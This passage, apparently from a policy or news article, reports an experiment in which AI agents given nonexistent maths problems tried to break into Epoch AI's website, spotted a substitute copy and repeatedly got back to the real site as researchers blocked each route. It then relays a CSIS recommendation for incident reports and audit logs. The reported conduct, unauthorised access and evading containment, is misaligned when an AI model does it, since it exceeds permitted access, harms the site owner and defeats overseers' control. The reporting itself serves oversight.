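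Testers had not solved these problems by the end of October. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* describes an experiment in which the company Trajectory Labs asked 80 agents built on Google's newest model to answer ten mathematics problems that did not exist. The agents could consult the website of the research organisation Epoch AI, and began trying to gain unauthorised access to it. Epoch AI noticed and agreed to let the test continue on a copy of its site. The agents identified the copy and got back to the real site more than once, as the researchers blocked each route.

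Companies and contractors also need to hear about each other's failures quickly. CSIS recommends that government agencies require incident reports and audit logs from the developers whose systems they buy. Such a requirement could have revealed Google's three break-ins in July instead of September.
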